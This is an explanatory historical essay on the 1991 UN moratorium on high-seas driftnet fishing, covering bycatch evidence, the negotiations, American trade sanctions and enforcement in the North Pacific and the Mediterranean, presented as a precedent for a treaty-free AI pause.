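# The 1991 UN driftnet moratorium as a precedent for a fast, treaty-free AI pause

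## High-seas driftnet fishing and the first limits on it, to 1989

A driftnet is a net that hangs like a curtain in open water and drifts unanchored, entangling what swims into it. During the 1980s hundreds of vessels from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fished the Pacific with driftnets tens of kilometres long, killing dolphins, seabirds, sharks and turtles along with the squid and tuna they were after. In December 1991 the United Nations General Assembly called for a worldwide halt to this kind of fishing on the high seas, the waters outside any state's jurisdiction, by the end of 1992. The call was not legally binding, but all three fleets stopped driftnetting in the North Pacific in December 1992, according to *Economic Effects of the United Nations Moratorium on High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (Huppert and Mittleman, 1993), a study for the US fisheries service.

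Some advocates of an AI pause, a temporary halt to developing AI systems more capable than existing ones, cite the driftnet moratorium as evidence that governments could act quickly and without a treaty. How well it supports their case depends partly on what came before the General Assembly's call. By the end of 1989, the fishing states faced an American law backed by trade penalties and a binding treaty among South Pacific countries.

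### The gear and the fleets

Driftnets are simple and very old. Floats hold up the top edge of the netting, weights pull down the bottom edge, and fish that push into a mesh catch behind the gills. Crews mostly fish at night, when the netting is harder to see. Nets in the squid fishery were typically 40 to 50 kilometres long, according to *Driftnet fisheries and their impacts on non-target species* (Northridge 1991), a worldwide review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The review includes an account from an observer aboard a Japanese squid vessel in 1986. The crew spent up to three hours in the late afternoon setting about 44 kilometres of net. They began hauling it in before sunrise, and hauling took between six and a half and ten and a half hours.

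Kazuo Sumi, a Japanese professor of international law, explained in FAO (1991), *The regulation of driftnet fishing on the high seas*, that squid crews built their driftnets from sections about 5 kilometres long, each made of 100 or so panels, and left gaps of 100 metres to a kilometre between sections. The gaps made the campaigners' phrase "walls of death" inexact, though Sumi conceded that nobody could regard fishing on this scale as normal. The slackness of the netting also affected what it caught. Net-makers measure slackness by the hanging ratio, the length of the rigged net divided by its length when fully stretched. Ordinary gillnets have a ratio of 0.5 to 0.7, while Japanese squid nets had a ratio of about 0.46. Below 0.5, the meshes deform and the net starts to tangle animals of many shapes as well as gilling fish of one size.

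Squid driftnets had to be long because each kilometre caught so little. According to the FAO review, a British crew in the early twentieth century could expect about 1,000 herring from a single 32-metre net, whereas the North Pacific squid fleet took only 45 to 50 squid per kilometre. A 40-kilometre set therefore brought in about 2,000 squid, and a short net did not pay. Cheap plastic twine, available since the 1950s, made the long nets affordable. Nylon is stronger than cotton or hemp of the same weight and lasts longer, and clear single-strand nylon is hard for fish to see. When the General Assembly first took up the subject, in resolution 44/225 of December 1989, it noted that the nets could reach or exceed 48 kilometres.

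Changes in the law of the sea drove many of the boats onto the high seas. Coastal states had claimed exclusive economic zones, in which they control fishing up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and the United States and the Soviet Union steadily cut the salmon fishing they allowed Japan inside theirs. Japanese salmon crews had been finding neon flying squid in the southern part of their grounds, and from 1978 many switched to catching it. Driftnets caught the squid more efficiently than jigging, which uses lures on lines. South Korean vessels joined in 1979 and Taiwanese vessels in 1980. Sumi attributed some of the growth in driftnet fishing for tuna to labour costs, because pole-and-line boats need large crews and young Japanese no longer wanted the work.

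The table lists the main fleets of the late 1980s, using figures from Northridge and from Huppert and Mittleman. Some boats worked in more than one fishery, so adding up the rows would count them more than once.

| Fishery | Fleet | Vessels | Reported or estimated catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Pacific squid | Japan | 463 (1988) | 157,773 (1988) |
| North Pacific squid | South Korea | 140 or 141 (1988) | 59,023 (1986) |
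| North Pacific squid | Taiwan | 166 or 179 (1988) | 21,807 (1985) |
| Large-mesh nets for tuna and billfish | Japan | 459 (1988) | 40,083 (1988) |
| South Pacific albacore tuna | Japan | 64 (1988/89) | 13,161 (1988/89) |
| South Pacific albacore tuna | Taiwan | 60 to 130 (1988/89) | 18,000 to 39,000 (1988/89) |
| North Pacific salmon, factory-ship fleet | Japan | 43 (1988) | 2,551 (1988) |

Even some of the vessel counts are uncertain. Taiwan's licences did not distinguish squid boats from large-mesh boats, and Taiwan did not answer Northridge's enquiries about its driftnet fleets. Japan's 459 large-mesh boats included more than 200 small ones that fished near the coast. When Japan began licensing this fishery for the high seas in 1989, it licensed 189 boats. The salmon fleet was much smaller than at its 1956 peak of about 500 catcher boats.

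### What else the nets caught

The best early evidence on bycatch, the animals fishers catch unintentionally, comes from 1989, when observers on 32 Japanese squid vessels recorded 1,402 fishing operations. The FAO review lists the catch as 3.1 million squid, 1.4 million pomfret (a fish the crews were not seeking), 58,100 blue sharks, 914 dolphins and porpoises, 539 albatrosses, 22 turtles and more than 8,000 shearwaters.

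To estimate the catch of all three squid fleets, Northridge needed to know how much net they set in a year. Japan had reported setting the equivalent of about 1.8 million kilometres in 1988. No such figure existed for South Korea and Taiwan, so Northridge assumed that boats set net in proportion to the squid they caught, and estimated a total of roughly 3 million kilometres for the three fleets. Multiplying this by the observers' catch rates gave an estimated 1989 catch of about 19,000 northern right whale dolphins, 11,000 Pacific white-sided dolphins, 6,000 Dall's porpoises, 2.4 million blue sharks and more than 350,000 shearwaters.

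Northridge called these totals "initial approximations only". The observers had watched a little over 2 per cent of the assumed netting, all of it on Japanese boats, in a year when the water was unusually warm. Catch rates also varied widely between sets of observations. For northern right whale dolphins, the 1989 rate was 6.4 per 1,000 kilometres of net, while Japanese observers in 1988 had found 4.3 and a much smaller American sample from 1986 gave 30.7. The same calculation gives an annual toll of about 13,000 at the 1988 rate and about 92,000 at the 1986 rate. The evidence from the South Pacific was even thinner. One estimate, of some 4,600 dolphins caught in the Tasman Sea in the 1989/90 season, came from 126 kilometres of observed net, and the reported rate for common dolphins implies that the observers saw about seven of them.

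Northridge concluded that, in almost all cases, too little was known about the size of the populations to judge what such losses meant for the species. William Burke, an American law professor writing in the FAO legal study, went further and argued that, with the possible exception of salmon, no established body of science supported the public furore over driftnets. He was writing in 1990, before most of the observer data had come in. But the large counts were real, and the fishing states could not show that the nets were harmless either.

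### Why no one could simply forbid it

A coastal state can ban driftnets in its own waters, and several did. On the high seas, freedom of fishing lets every state allow its nationals to fish, and a vessel is subject mainly to the authority of its flag state, where it is registered. Burke and Sumi both noted that this freedom had traditionally covered every kind of fishing gear. Coastal states had tried before to extend their authority beyond their own waters and failed. In 1893 an international tribunal rejected an American claim to protect fur seals that swam beyond the three-mile limit off Alaska.

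The freedom to fish the high seas is limited by a duty to conserve the marine life there and to cooperate with other states in doing so. By the 1980s lawyers widely accepted that this duty bound all states by custom, but it was weak in practice. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states that fish the same waters must negotiate over conservation measures but need not reach agreement, and the Convention does not specify who decides how much fishing is too much. South Korea still held to the traditional position. In a letter to American officials that the US Marine Mammal Commission later reprinted, its fisheries administration invoked the "responsibility and initiative of the flag state", though in the same sentence it accepted a monitoring programme for 1989 and 1990.

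That left two main ways for states to act together. The first was a treaty, which creates legal duties only for states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying. A state that stays out is not bound unless the rule becomes so widely accepted that it becomes customary law. The second was a resolution of the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote. No state can block a resolution alone, and the Assembly can adopt one within weeks. On a matter such as fishing, however, the Assembly only recommends, and a state that ignores the recommendation breaks no law. Lawyers call such non-binding commitments and recommendations soft law. In 1989 two of the three main driftnet fleets came from outside the UN's membership. South Korea joined only in 1991, and Taiwan had had no seat since 1971.

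A moratorium is a suspension of an activity, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. States can agree to one in a treaty or recommend one in a resolution, so a moratorium may or may not be legally binding.

### Pressure from the United States and the South Pacific

American salmon fishers were among the first to press for limits. They suspected the Asian squid fleets of taking salmon that had hatched in American rivers, and in December 1987 Congress passed the Driftnet Impact Monitoring, Assessment and Control Act. The Act required the US government to seek agreements with the driftnet states on counting the American fish and other animals killed in their nets, but it did not ban anything on the high seas. Any government that had not agreed by 29 June 1989 risked formal certification as an offender, after which the president could embargo its fish products.

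All three fleets accepted observers. Japan signed an agreement with the United States and Canada, South Korea signed one with the United States, and Taiwan made its agreement through the unofficial offices that handle its relations with the United States. According to NOAA, the US oceans agency, the United States had 58 observers on vessels from all three fleets by 1990, and they monitored more than 2,100 fishing operations. So the threat of a closed market, without any treaty among the fishing states as a group, had produced most of the data that the later debate at the UN relied on.

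Environmental groups extended the case against driftnets beyond salmon. Earthtrust, an American group, told a Senate committee in May 1989 that driftnets could push species towards extinction, and Greenpeace campaigned in both the North and South Pacific. Some of the opponents' claims were doubtful. Campaigners said that lost nets go on fishing for years, but Burke reported that people who knew the gear expected a loose driftnet to roll into a ball within about a week. An Alaskan fishing association put the squid fleets' annual salmon catch at 20 to 100 million pounds, whereas the observers in 1989 counted 79 salmon and trout. That comparison is biased in the fleets' favour, however, because a crew intending to poach salmon would be unlikely to do so in front of an observer, and American enforcement officers were pursuing Taiwanese vessels for salmon poaching.

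Driftnet fishing in the South Pacific expanded suddenly in the late 1980s. Between 10 and 20 Japanese driftnet vessels had fished there each season since 1983. In 1988 a lawsuit by Alaskan fishers and conservation groups shut Japan's salmon driftnetters out of American waters, and many of them reportedly went south. As many as 194 Japanese and Taiwanese vessels fished for albacore in the South Pacific in the 1988/89 season. Island governments whose economies depended on tuna feared for the stock. The FAO review found no decline in the Japanese fleet's catch rates, but it had no reliable figures for the Taiwanese fleet.

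Pacific island countries had already met in Suva, Fiji, in November 1988 to discuss how to discourage driftnet fishing, which NOAA noted was legal on the high seas. Under protest, Japan and Taiwan agreed to cut their fleets to 20 and 24 vessels, and South Korea withdrew its single exploratory vessel. On 11 July 1989 the South Pacific Forum, the region's meeting of heads of government, adopted the Tarawa Declaration, which called on Japan and Taiwan to follow South Korea's example immediately and resolved to seek a regional ban.

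The ban took four months to write. Delegates from 21 countries and territories met in Wellington from 21 to 24 November 1989 (United Nations, 1989) and on the last day adopted the Convention for the Prohibition of Fishing with Long Driftnets in the South Pacific. It entered into force on 17 May 1991. The Convention applies to nets longer than 2.5 kilometres and covers an area from 10 degrees north to 50 degrees south and from 130 degrees east to 120 degrees west. Each party must forbid its own nationals and vessels to fish with these nets anywhere in that area. In its own waters, it must forbid everyone to use them or to transfer their catch from ship to ship. Parties may also close their ports to driftnet vessels and ban imports of fish caught with the nets.

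The convention was open to members of the Forum Fisheries Agency (the island states with Australia and New Zealand), states responsible for territories in the area, and authorised territories themselves, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention for the Prohibition of Fishing with Long Driftnets* page. The United States, which has such territories, announced in October 1990 that it would sign. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not join. The drafters had prepared a separate protocol for states whose vessels fished in the area, but no one could compel those states to join it. The parties could deny driftnet crews the use of their waters, harbours and markets, which gave them some leverage over vessels fishing far from home. They had no such leverage in the North Pacific, where the squid fleets, 777 vessels in 1989 by Huppert and Mittleman's count, worked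 well north of the treaty's boundary.

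## From a conditional to a full moratorium, 1989 to 1991

The General Assembly reached a full moratorium in two steps. In December 1989 it recommended that large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas stop by mid-1992, but exempted any region where the states concerned had taken effective measures against unacceptable harm. In December 1991 it dropped the exemption. Negotiating the second text took only ten weeks, from 11 October to 20 December, but the negotiators already had two years of observer data and a deadline.

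### The compromise of 1989

In early November 1989 two rival drafts came before the Second Committee, where UN members negotiate the General Assembly's economic and environmental resolutions. The United States, Canada, New Zealand and several Pacific island states were among the sponsors of the stricter one, the UN General Assembly's draft on large-scale pelagic (open-sea) driftnet fishing (November 1989). It called for an immediate ban in the South Pacific. Everywhere else, driftnetting would stop by 30 June 1992 "unless or until it is agreed" that states could prevent its unacceptable impact. Burke pointed out that this would end the fishing unless its defenders could secure such an agreement, according to *International Regulation of Driftnet Fishing* (1993), an American law review article. The same article describes Japan's draft, which put the burden on driftnetting's opponents, because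 states would regularly review the data and impose a moratorium only if the data confirmed the need. Japan and Taiwan said that several years of research were needed first, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Drift-Net Fishing to Be Banned in S. Pacific*.

David Payton of New Zealand, a vice-chairman of the committee, wrote a compromise after informal talks on both drafts. The Assembly adopted a slightly edited version on 22 December 1989, without a vote, as *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1989), or resolution 44/225. In its first three paragraphs the Assembly asked states to cooperate on conservation, share statistically sound data, and review the best available evidence by 30 June 1991. The fourth paragraph contained the restrictions:

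- **All high seas:** moratoria on large-scale driftnetting by 30 June 1992. A region could avoid the moratorium, or have it lifted, if states took "effective conservation and management measures" to prevent unacceptable impacts. Those measures had to rest on statistically sound analysis made jointly by the parties with an interest in the region's fish.
- **South Pacific:** immediate reductions, leading to a complete stop by 1 July 1991, as an interim measure until the parties agreed on how to manage albacore tuna.
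- **North Pacific and other oceans:** an immediate end to further expansion, which states could review on the same conditions as the moratoria.

The remaining paragraphs dealt with research and reporting. The Assembly did not restrict small-scale coastal driftnetting, especially that of developing countries, or specify how long a net had to be to count as "large-scale". The 2.5-kilometre limit came from the South Pacific convention that states had adopted at Wellington a month earlier.

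The American side had given up its immediate South Pacific ban and some of its language. Its draft had called driftnetting "an indiscriminate fishing method", whereas the Assembly agreed only that it "can be" highly indiscriminate. But driftnet fishing was still to stop in June 1992 if nobody acted. To keep fishing, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan needed both effective measures and a joint analysis to support them, so they could not declare their own fisheries safe. The resolution's weakness was that the Assembly had neither defined "unacceptable" nor chosen anyone to decide whether a region had met the condition.

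A year later the UN General Assembly reaffirmed all this in resolution 45/197, again without a vote. Japan and the United States both sponsored the 1990 draft. Its sponsors welcomed an early withdrawal from the South Pacific, where Japan had suspended driftnetting in August 1990, but worried about reports of expansion into the Atlantic and of owners re-registering their vessels in other countries. They addressed their demands to all "members of the international community", wording broad enough to cover Taiwan, which had no UN seat.

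### What the observers found

The condition in resolution 44/225 made the observer programmes much more important than Congress had expected when it passed the law behind them. Japan had accepted observers on 23 June 1989, six days before the deadline in that law. South Korea and Taiwan missed the deadline, and the United States certified both as offenders but imposed no sanctions. Under the agreements, observers counted the catch and satellite transmitters showed where the vessels were fishing.

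Japan cooperated without giving up its legal position. In a letter reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission, a Japanese fisheries official insisted that high-seas research was the responsibility of the flag state. The United States protested when Japan moved the northern boundary of its squid grounds for July and August, according to a summary in the University of Oregon's database of environmental agreements. The US and Japanese governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1991), which covered Japanese vessels, expired on 30 June 1992, the date by which the Assembly wanted moratoria in place.

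Observers covered only 4 per cent of Japan's squid fishery in 1989, as the Bangor Daily News reported in *U.N. bans drift nets*. In 1990 the three governments placed 35 American, 29 Japanese and 10 Canadian observers on 74 vessels, covering about 10 per cent of the fishery. The table gives their counts and rough totals for the whole Japanese squid fleet, calculated by dividing each count by the share of the fishery observed.

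| Animal | Counted, 1989 | Implied fleet total, 1989 | Counted, 1990 | Implied fleet total, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squid | 3.1 million | 78 million | 7.9 million | 79 million |
| Pomfret | 1.4 million | 35 million | 3.2 million | 32 million |
| Blue sharks | 58,100 | 1.5 million | 81,956 | 820,000 |
| Seabirds | 9,173 | 229,000 | 30,464 | 305,000 |
| Dolphins | 914 | 23,000 | 1,758 | 18,000 |
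| Salmon and trout | 79 | 2,000 | 9,747 | 97,000 |

These totals assume that the unobserved boats fished like the observed ones. The squid and pomfret totals agree closely between the two years, which suggests that the coverage figures are about right. The dolphin totals are also fairly close. But observers counted more than 120 times as many salmon in 1990 as in 1989, so the 1989 figure had been a poor guide to the salmon catch. Even so, 97,000 salmon at ten pounds each would come to less than a million pounds, far below the low end of the Alaskan fishing association's estimate.

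NOAA Fisheries' *High-Seas Driftnet Fisheries of Japan, Korea and Taiwan in the North Pacific* reports that observers also worked on South Korean and Taiwanese vessels in 1990 and 1991, and for one season on Japan's large-mesh boats. Combining the results took longer. A memo filed with the Republic of China Council of Agriculture and US National Marine Fisheries Service's *1990 Observations of the Taiwanese High Seas Driftnet Fisheries* called for an estimate of bycatch across all three fleets, but its writer did not yet know who would produce it or when.

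In June 1991, when the Assembly's review was due, scientists from Japan, the United States, Canada, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia met at Sidney, British Columbia, to examine the evidence species by species. Yoshio Hatano, Japan's ambassador to the UN, described the meeting in *Letter dated 14 November 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Japan*. He wrote that the scientists agreed that Japanese squid driftnetting did not harm the stocks of most species, whether or not the crews were targeting them, but wanted more data on certain others. According to Hatano, none of them thought the fishing had to stop immediately to prevent irreparable damage to any species.

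Hatano was arguing for one side, and the phrase "most species" allows for serious harm to a few. But the other side did not get a finding of harm that all the scientists agreed on. Researchers presented the same data in Tokyo that November, at a symposium under the International North Pacific Fisheries Commission, which Canada, Japan and the United States had set up.

Resolution 44/225 also required the fishing states to show that they could prevent unacceptable harm. Japan tested one promising idea in the summer of 1991, when six commercial squid vessels compared ordinary driftnets with nets set two metres below the surface. Hayase and Yatsu (1993), in *Preliminary report of a squid subsurface driftnet experiment in the north Pacific*, reported that the deeper nets caught far fewer seabirds and pomfret, but also far fewer squid, which made the nets less attractive to the crews. Results for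 fur seals, small cetaceans (dolphins and porpoises) and turtles varied considerably from vessel to vessel. So a few months before the 1992 deadline, Japan had no tested modification that reliably kept marine mammals out of the nets.

### How the exemption disappeared

On 11 October 1991 the Second Committee again had two drafts before it. The United States and several other states proposed ending all large-scale driftnetting on the high seas by 30 June 1992, with no exemption. Japan proposed reaffirming resolution 44/225 and commissioning further studies. Both texts are in *Development and International Economic Cooperation* (1991), the committee's report to the Assembly.

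Hatano's letter of 14 November defended the Japanese draft. He complained that the Americans and their allies were abandoning a bargain everyone had accepted in 1989, with seven months left before the decision on a moratorium was due. He said that if they only wanted to restate resolution 44/225, as they claimed, they could simply reaffirm it. He also argued that nobody had demonstrated the need for a moratorium. That argument reversed the 1989 bargain, because the text Japan had accepted called for a moratorium unless states took measures to prevent an unacceptable impact, whereas Hatano now wanted proof of such an impact first.

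Japan changed course within two weeks. Its negotiators reached a compromise with the United States at the UN on 25 November, and the cabinet approved it the next day, according to *Environmentalists Finally Hook Japan to End the Use of Drift Net Fishing* (1991), a report in a law enforcement newsletter. By then Japan had few allies and risked losing customers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korea Pressed to Ban Drift Nets* (1991), Taiwan had announced in August that it would phase out driftnets by the following July, and the US Senate had approved a ban that same month on marine products from countries that defied the 1989 resolution. The article also reported that Japanese fishermen estimated a ban would cost them and squid processors $770 million a year. The government was considering compensation.

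The Assembly adopted the compromise on 20 December 1991 as resolution 46/215, *Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing and Its Impact on the Living Marine Resources*. The table shows what changed from the American-led draft.

| Point | Draft of 11 October 1991 | Resolution 46/215 |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | By 30 June 1992 | By 31 December 1992 |
| Interim step | None | Fishing effort down 50 per cent by 30 June 1992 |
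| Harm to marine life | States "have concluded" that there are "major adverse impacts" | Some states "have failed to conclude" that there is "no adverse impact" |
| Prevention | No evidence that states can prevent the impacts | No evidence that they can "fully" prevent the impact |
| Fishing communities | Not mentioned | A moratorium "will have adverse socio-economic effects" on them |

Japan gave up its exemption and withdrew its own draft. According to the Bangor Daily News, it also co-sponsored the resolution. In return, its fleet got six months more than either the American draft or the default date set in 1989 would have allowed. The United States got a halt with no exemption, but it had to accept the delay and drop the claim that reviewers had found major harm. The double negative that replaced this claim reflects the reversed burden of proof, under which driftnetting had to stop because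 its defenders had not shown it to be safe.

States were to begin the cut on 1 January 1992 by reducing the number of vessels, the length of the nets and the area fished, and they were not to open new grounds in the meantime. The Assembly encouraged them to act "individually and collectively" to prevent driftnetting after the deadline and invited reports of violations, but it provided no means of enforcement and did not say when the moratorium might end. It presented the new resolution as a way of implementing resolution 44/225 and never expressly repealed the clause in that older resolution that allowed a region's moratorium to be lifted.

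South Korea was the last of the three driftnet fishing powers to accept the moratorium. When Japan reversed its position, an official at the South Korean embassy in Washington told the Los Angeles Times that Japan could convert its newer boats to other work, but that South Korea's ageing ones were fit only for hauling "garbage and waste". The official added that South Korea's position could change, and by the time the resolution passed, all three had agreed to comply.

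No state asked for a vote in the committee on 6 December or in the full Assembly two weeks later. The UN General Assembly's committee report gives no reasons, but the incentives are fairly clear. Taiwan could not vote, Japan had already settled, and South Korea, a new UN member, would have been alone in opposing a resolution that was going to pass. Voting against it would have drawn attention to South Korea, which still sold fish to the United States, and gained it little, since the resolution was not binding. The sponsors also had reason to prefer consensus, because the driftnet states could much more easily have ignored a recommendation they had openly rejected.

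### Did the evidence justify the halt?

After the moratorium had begun, Burke returned to the subject with Freeberg and Miles. Their *United Nations Resolutions on Driftnet Fishing* (1994) argued that the resolutions were procedurally flawed and not supported by the best available science. Hatano had made similar complaints before the resolution passed.

The critics' procedural objection had merit. In 1989 the Assembly had recommended deciding region by region, based on joint analysis. In 1991 it called for a halt in every ocean, although the observer data came from the North Pacific. However, the Assembly was free to change its position because its earlier recommendations did not bind it, and Japan had agreed to the change, though under pressure.

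The scientific dispute is harder to settle because, as Northridge had found, nobody knew enough about most of the populations to say how the losses affected them. Hatano also noted that tuna fishing with purse seines, nets that crews close around a school of fish, had killed 50,000 marine mammals in the eastern Pacific in 1990, more than twice the number of dolphins and porpoises caught in North Pacific driftnets. The Assembly had not called for a halt to purse-seine fishing for tuna.

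Some of the most quoted numbers on both sides were poor measures of harm. The State Department justified the moratorium partly by the 41 million or more unwanted animals killed in the Japanese squid fishery. If the 1990 counts are representative, about nine in ten of these were pomfret, which Hatano described as abundant. Japan answered that unwanted animals made up 28 per cent of the catch, comparable to trawling, and that it could lower the figure drastically by selling the pomfret as food. On the 1990 counts, keeping the pomfret would have cut the unwanted share from 31 per cent to about 3 per cent without saving any dolphins.

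The reply to the critics is the precautionary argument that regulators should not wait for proof of damage that may be serious and slow to reverse. *International Regulation of Driftnet Fishing* cites Greenpeace's testimony to the US Senate that most sharks mature and reproduce slowly, so they are highly vulnerable to overfishing. By the time a decline showed up in the data, recovery could take many years. This is a good reason to limit a fishery that may have killed around a million blue sharks a year, but it does not by itself show that the limit had to be zero. Hardly any fishery could meet a demand for evidence that states can "fully" prevent harm.

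In the North Pacific, though, the precautionary side has the stronger argument even under the more lenient test of 1989. The fishing states had accepted that driftnetting would stop unless they took effective measures, and they had none ready that worked reliably for marine mammals. The Assembly had much less evidence of harm in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans, but it had reports that fleets were trying to expand there. According to the Bangor Daily News, the restrictions on the South Pacific had already pushed many vessels into other waters. A halt confined to the North Pacific would have given several hundred more a reason to move.

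## Compliance, enforcement and violations since 1992

The moratorium succeeded where driftnetting had been heaviest, in the North Pacific. The three Asian squid fleets, which had 777 vessels in 1989, stopped driftnetting by the deadline. In the Mediterranean, Italian boats kept setting long driftnets for years afterward, and Moroccan boats still catch swordfish with driftnets. In the Indian Ocean, Iran alone had 752 driftnet vessels working beyond its own waters in 2009.

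### The end of the Asian fleets

FAO told the UN Secretary-General in July 1996 that it had no reports of Asian vessels using large-scale driftnets in 1995/96. It credited the fishing governments' policy of decommissioning driftnet vessels, but didn't say how many they had retired or what they had paid. The Secretary-General's report, the UN General Assembly's *Law of the Sea* (1996), also cites the South Pacific Commission, which knew of no large-scale driftnetting in its region since the 1991 resolution, and Canada, which described the "virtual elimination" of driftnetting in the North Pacific.

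A lack of reported driftnetting is weak evidence of compliance by itself. FAO's members did not report specifically on driftnetting, and few answered its questionnaires about their fleets. In the late 1990s FAO knew of boats still using nets longer than 2.5 kilometres only in the Mediterranean, yet Iranian and Pakistani driftnetters had been fishing on the high seas of the Indian Ocean since the late 1980s. The evidence for the North Pacific is much better because several governments sent ships and aircraft to look for driftnetters.

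In December 1993 the UN General Assembly expressed concern about reported violations and asked for yearly updates. In 1994 it acknowledged "substantial progress" but urged governments to punish their own nationals and vessels for violations. By 1998 it was worried that enforcement in one region would push the nets into another (*Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing, unauthorized fishing in zones of national jurisdiction*, 1998). None of these texts added a UN penalty for violations.

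### The American sanctions law

President George H. W. Bush signed the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act on 2 November 1992, eight weeks before the deadline. Under the 1987 law the president could choose whether to embargo an offender's fish. The new Act made a fish embargo compulsory if talks failed. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2016), a report to Congress, sets out the steps:

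1. The Secretary of Commerce identifies a country whose nationals or vessels are conducting large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas.
2. The Treasury denies that country's large-scale driftnet vessels entry to American ports and waters.
3. Within 30 days, the president opens consultations to obtain an agreement that will end the fishing immediately.
4. If the consultations have not succeeded within 90 days, the president must order a ban on imports of the country's fish, fish products and sport fishing equipment. The Treasury has 45 days to put the ban into effect.
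5. If the country has still not stopped within six months, or if it retaliates, the Secretary of Commerce certifies this to the president. The president may then embargo other goods under the Pelly Amendment, an older American law, as far as international trade rules allow.

A country could therefore lose its American fish market within about five and a half months of being identified. The process was weakest at the first step, because nothing happened until the Secretary of Commerce identified a country, and in Italy's case that took more than three years.

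In 1995 Congress passed a second law, the High Seas Driftnet Fishing Moratorium Protection Act. It forbids the US government to enter any international agreement that would prevent full implementation of the 1991 resolution, so domestic law now restricts the government on the basis of a recommendation that was not internationally binding. Congress later used the same law against many kinds of illegal fishing. The procedure is slower than the 1992 one. Oceana's *NOAA’s Report Outlines Progress in Fight Against IUU Fishing* (2026) explains that an identified country has two years of consultation before it risks closed ports and import bans.

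### Patrols and seizures in the North Pacific

Flag states kept authority over their vessels on the high seas, so a patrol that found a driftnetter usually had to involve the vessel's own government. The United States announced in March 1993 that it would follow this procedure but would penalise stateless vessels itself.

Two months later the US Coast Guard boarded two Chinese driftnetters 800 miles south of Alaska and ordered them home. Chesemore's *United Nations Bans the Use of Drift Nets* describes this as the first documented violation. Press reports that year suggested some Taiwanese owners were evading Taiwan's ban by flying the Chinese flag. In December 1993 China and the United States agreed that each could board the other's vessels if it suspected them of driftnetting. Chinese officers also began sailing on American cutters. By 2016 China had sent 103 officers, and the arrangement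 had led to 18 interdictions and enforcement actions.

Vessels without a flag had less protection than flagged ones. In July 1995 American fishermen reported a flagless driftnetter, and a Coast Guard aircraft filmed it fishing. A cutter chased it for five days, seized it and had it towed to Guam. The master, a Taiwanese citizen, received six months in jail and an $8,000 fine for refusing to let officers aboard. A year later another cutter found a driftnetter flying Taiwan's flag. The cutter's crew watched it until Taiwanese enforcement vessels arrived to take custody.

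Canada has flown patrols since 1993, with fishery officers aboard military aircraft operating from northern Japan. It coordinates the patrols with Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States through the North Pacific Anadromous Fish Commission, set up under a treaty that bans salmon fishing on the high seas. The commission has no authority over vessels from non-member states when they fish for other species. The table groups the yearly figures that the National Marine Fisheries Service published for the commission's members and for China and Taiwan.

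| Years | Sightings of driftnet vessels | Vessels apprehended |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 7 | 1 |
| 2003–2005 | 65 | 7 |
| 2006–2008 | 169 | 9 |
| 2009–2011 | 7 | 3 |
| 2012–2016 | 4 | 2 |

These figures count sightings, so they may include the same vessel several times. They also depend on where and when patrols looked. Most patrols took place in summer until 2005, when Japan searched the far northwest in September and October and made 11 of the year's 18 sightings. In 2006 the total rose to 98, and none of those sightings led to a seizure. The agency could not tell whether illegal fishing had grown or patrols had discovered an existing autumn fishery.

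The fall in sightings after 2008 is more convincing. In 2016 the Coast Guard spent 91 days at sea and 264 hours in the air, close to the 93 days and 294 hours it logged in 1995. American patrols identified 1,260 vessels in 2016 and suspected none of driftnetting. Canada and Japan reported one suspect each, but Canada's was inside Russia's zone and Japan's had no net in the water. Even if every sighting in 2006 had been of a different boat, the total would have been about an eighth of the 1989 squid fleet. Patrols surely missed some illegal boats, but they could hardly have missed a fleet as large as the old one.

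### The Mediterranean

The moratorium also applied to the Mediterranean, since the UN General Assembly (1991) had expressly included "enclosed seas and semi-enclosed seas". European Community law also legally bound Italy to a limit of 2.5 kilometres of driftnet per vessel. Italy still had about 650 large-scale driftnet vessels in 1996. Their owners said that swordfish fishing was unprofitable with less than 9 kilometres of net, and asked the government either to legalise such nets or to compensate them for giving up.

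Inspections of Italian driftnetters found violations on most boats. Greenpeace reported to the Secretary-General that a European Commission patrol vessel had inspected 16 of them on the high seas in May and June 1996 and found illegal nets on 15. The Italian coast guard sent 44 boats back to the Sicilian port of Lipari, and 33 of them had been using illegal nets. Greenpeace wanted tougher action, but these findings came from official inspectors.

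Environmental groups had sued the US State Department for failing to act against Italy under the 1992 Act. On 28 March 1996, the Secretary of Commerce identified Italy as a driftnet-fishing nation. Italy then had until 28 July to reach an agreement or face a ban on seafood exports that FAO valued at about $1.2 billion a year. It agreed to measures to end the fishing and avoided the ban. Its fisheries directorate had proposed compensation of 100 billion lire, about $100,000 per vessel at the exchange rate of the time. Under the agreement, Italy and the European Union (EU) would jointly pay to retire driftnetters or convert them to other fishing, starting before the 1997 season.

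Even so, driftnet fishing did not end promptly. In the late 1990s FAO still named Italian and French boats as the main users of long driftnets in the Mediterranean. In 1998 the EU agreed to ban driftnetting for tuna, swordfish and similar species from 2002. The National Marine Fisheries Service concluded from later European court rulings that member states had complied poorly, and noted that the boats easily escaped control because they were small and did not fish together. The United States received no documented sightings of Italian driftnetters on the high seas from 2009 to 2014, and in 2015 it stopped requiring proof that Italian fish had not come from driftnets. Environmental groups still reported long nets on Italian boats and docks. Under the 1995 law the United States also identified Italy for breaking tuna rules, including those on driftnets. Italy responded with stricter decrees,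 according to NOAA Fisheries' *NOAA Engagement With Nations and Entities Under the Moratorium Protection Act*.

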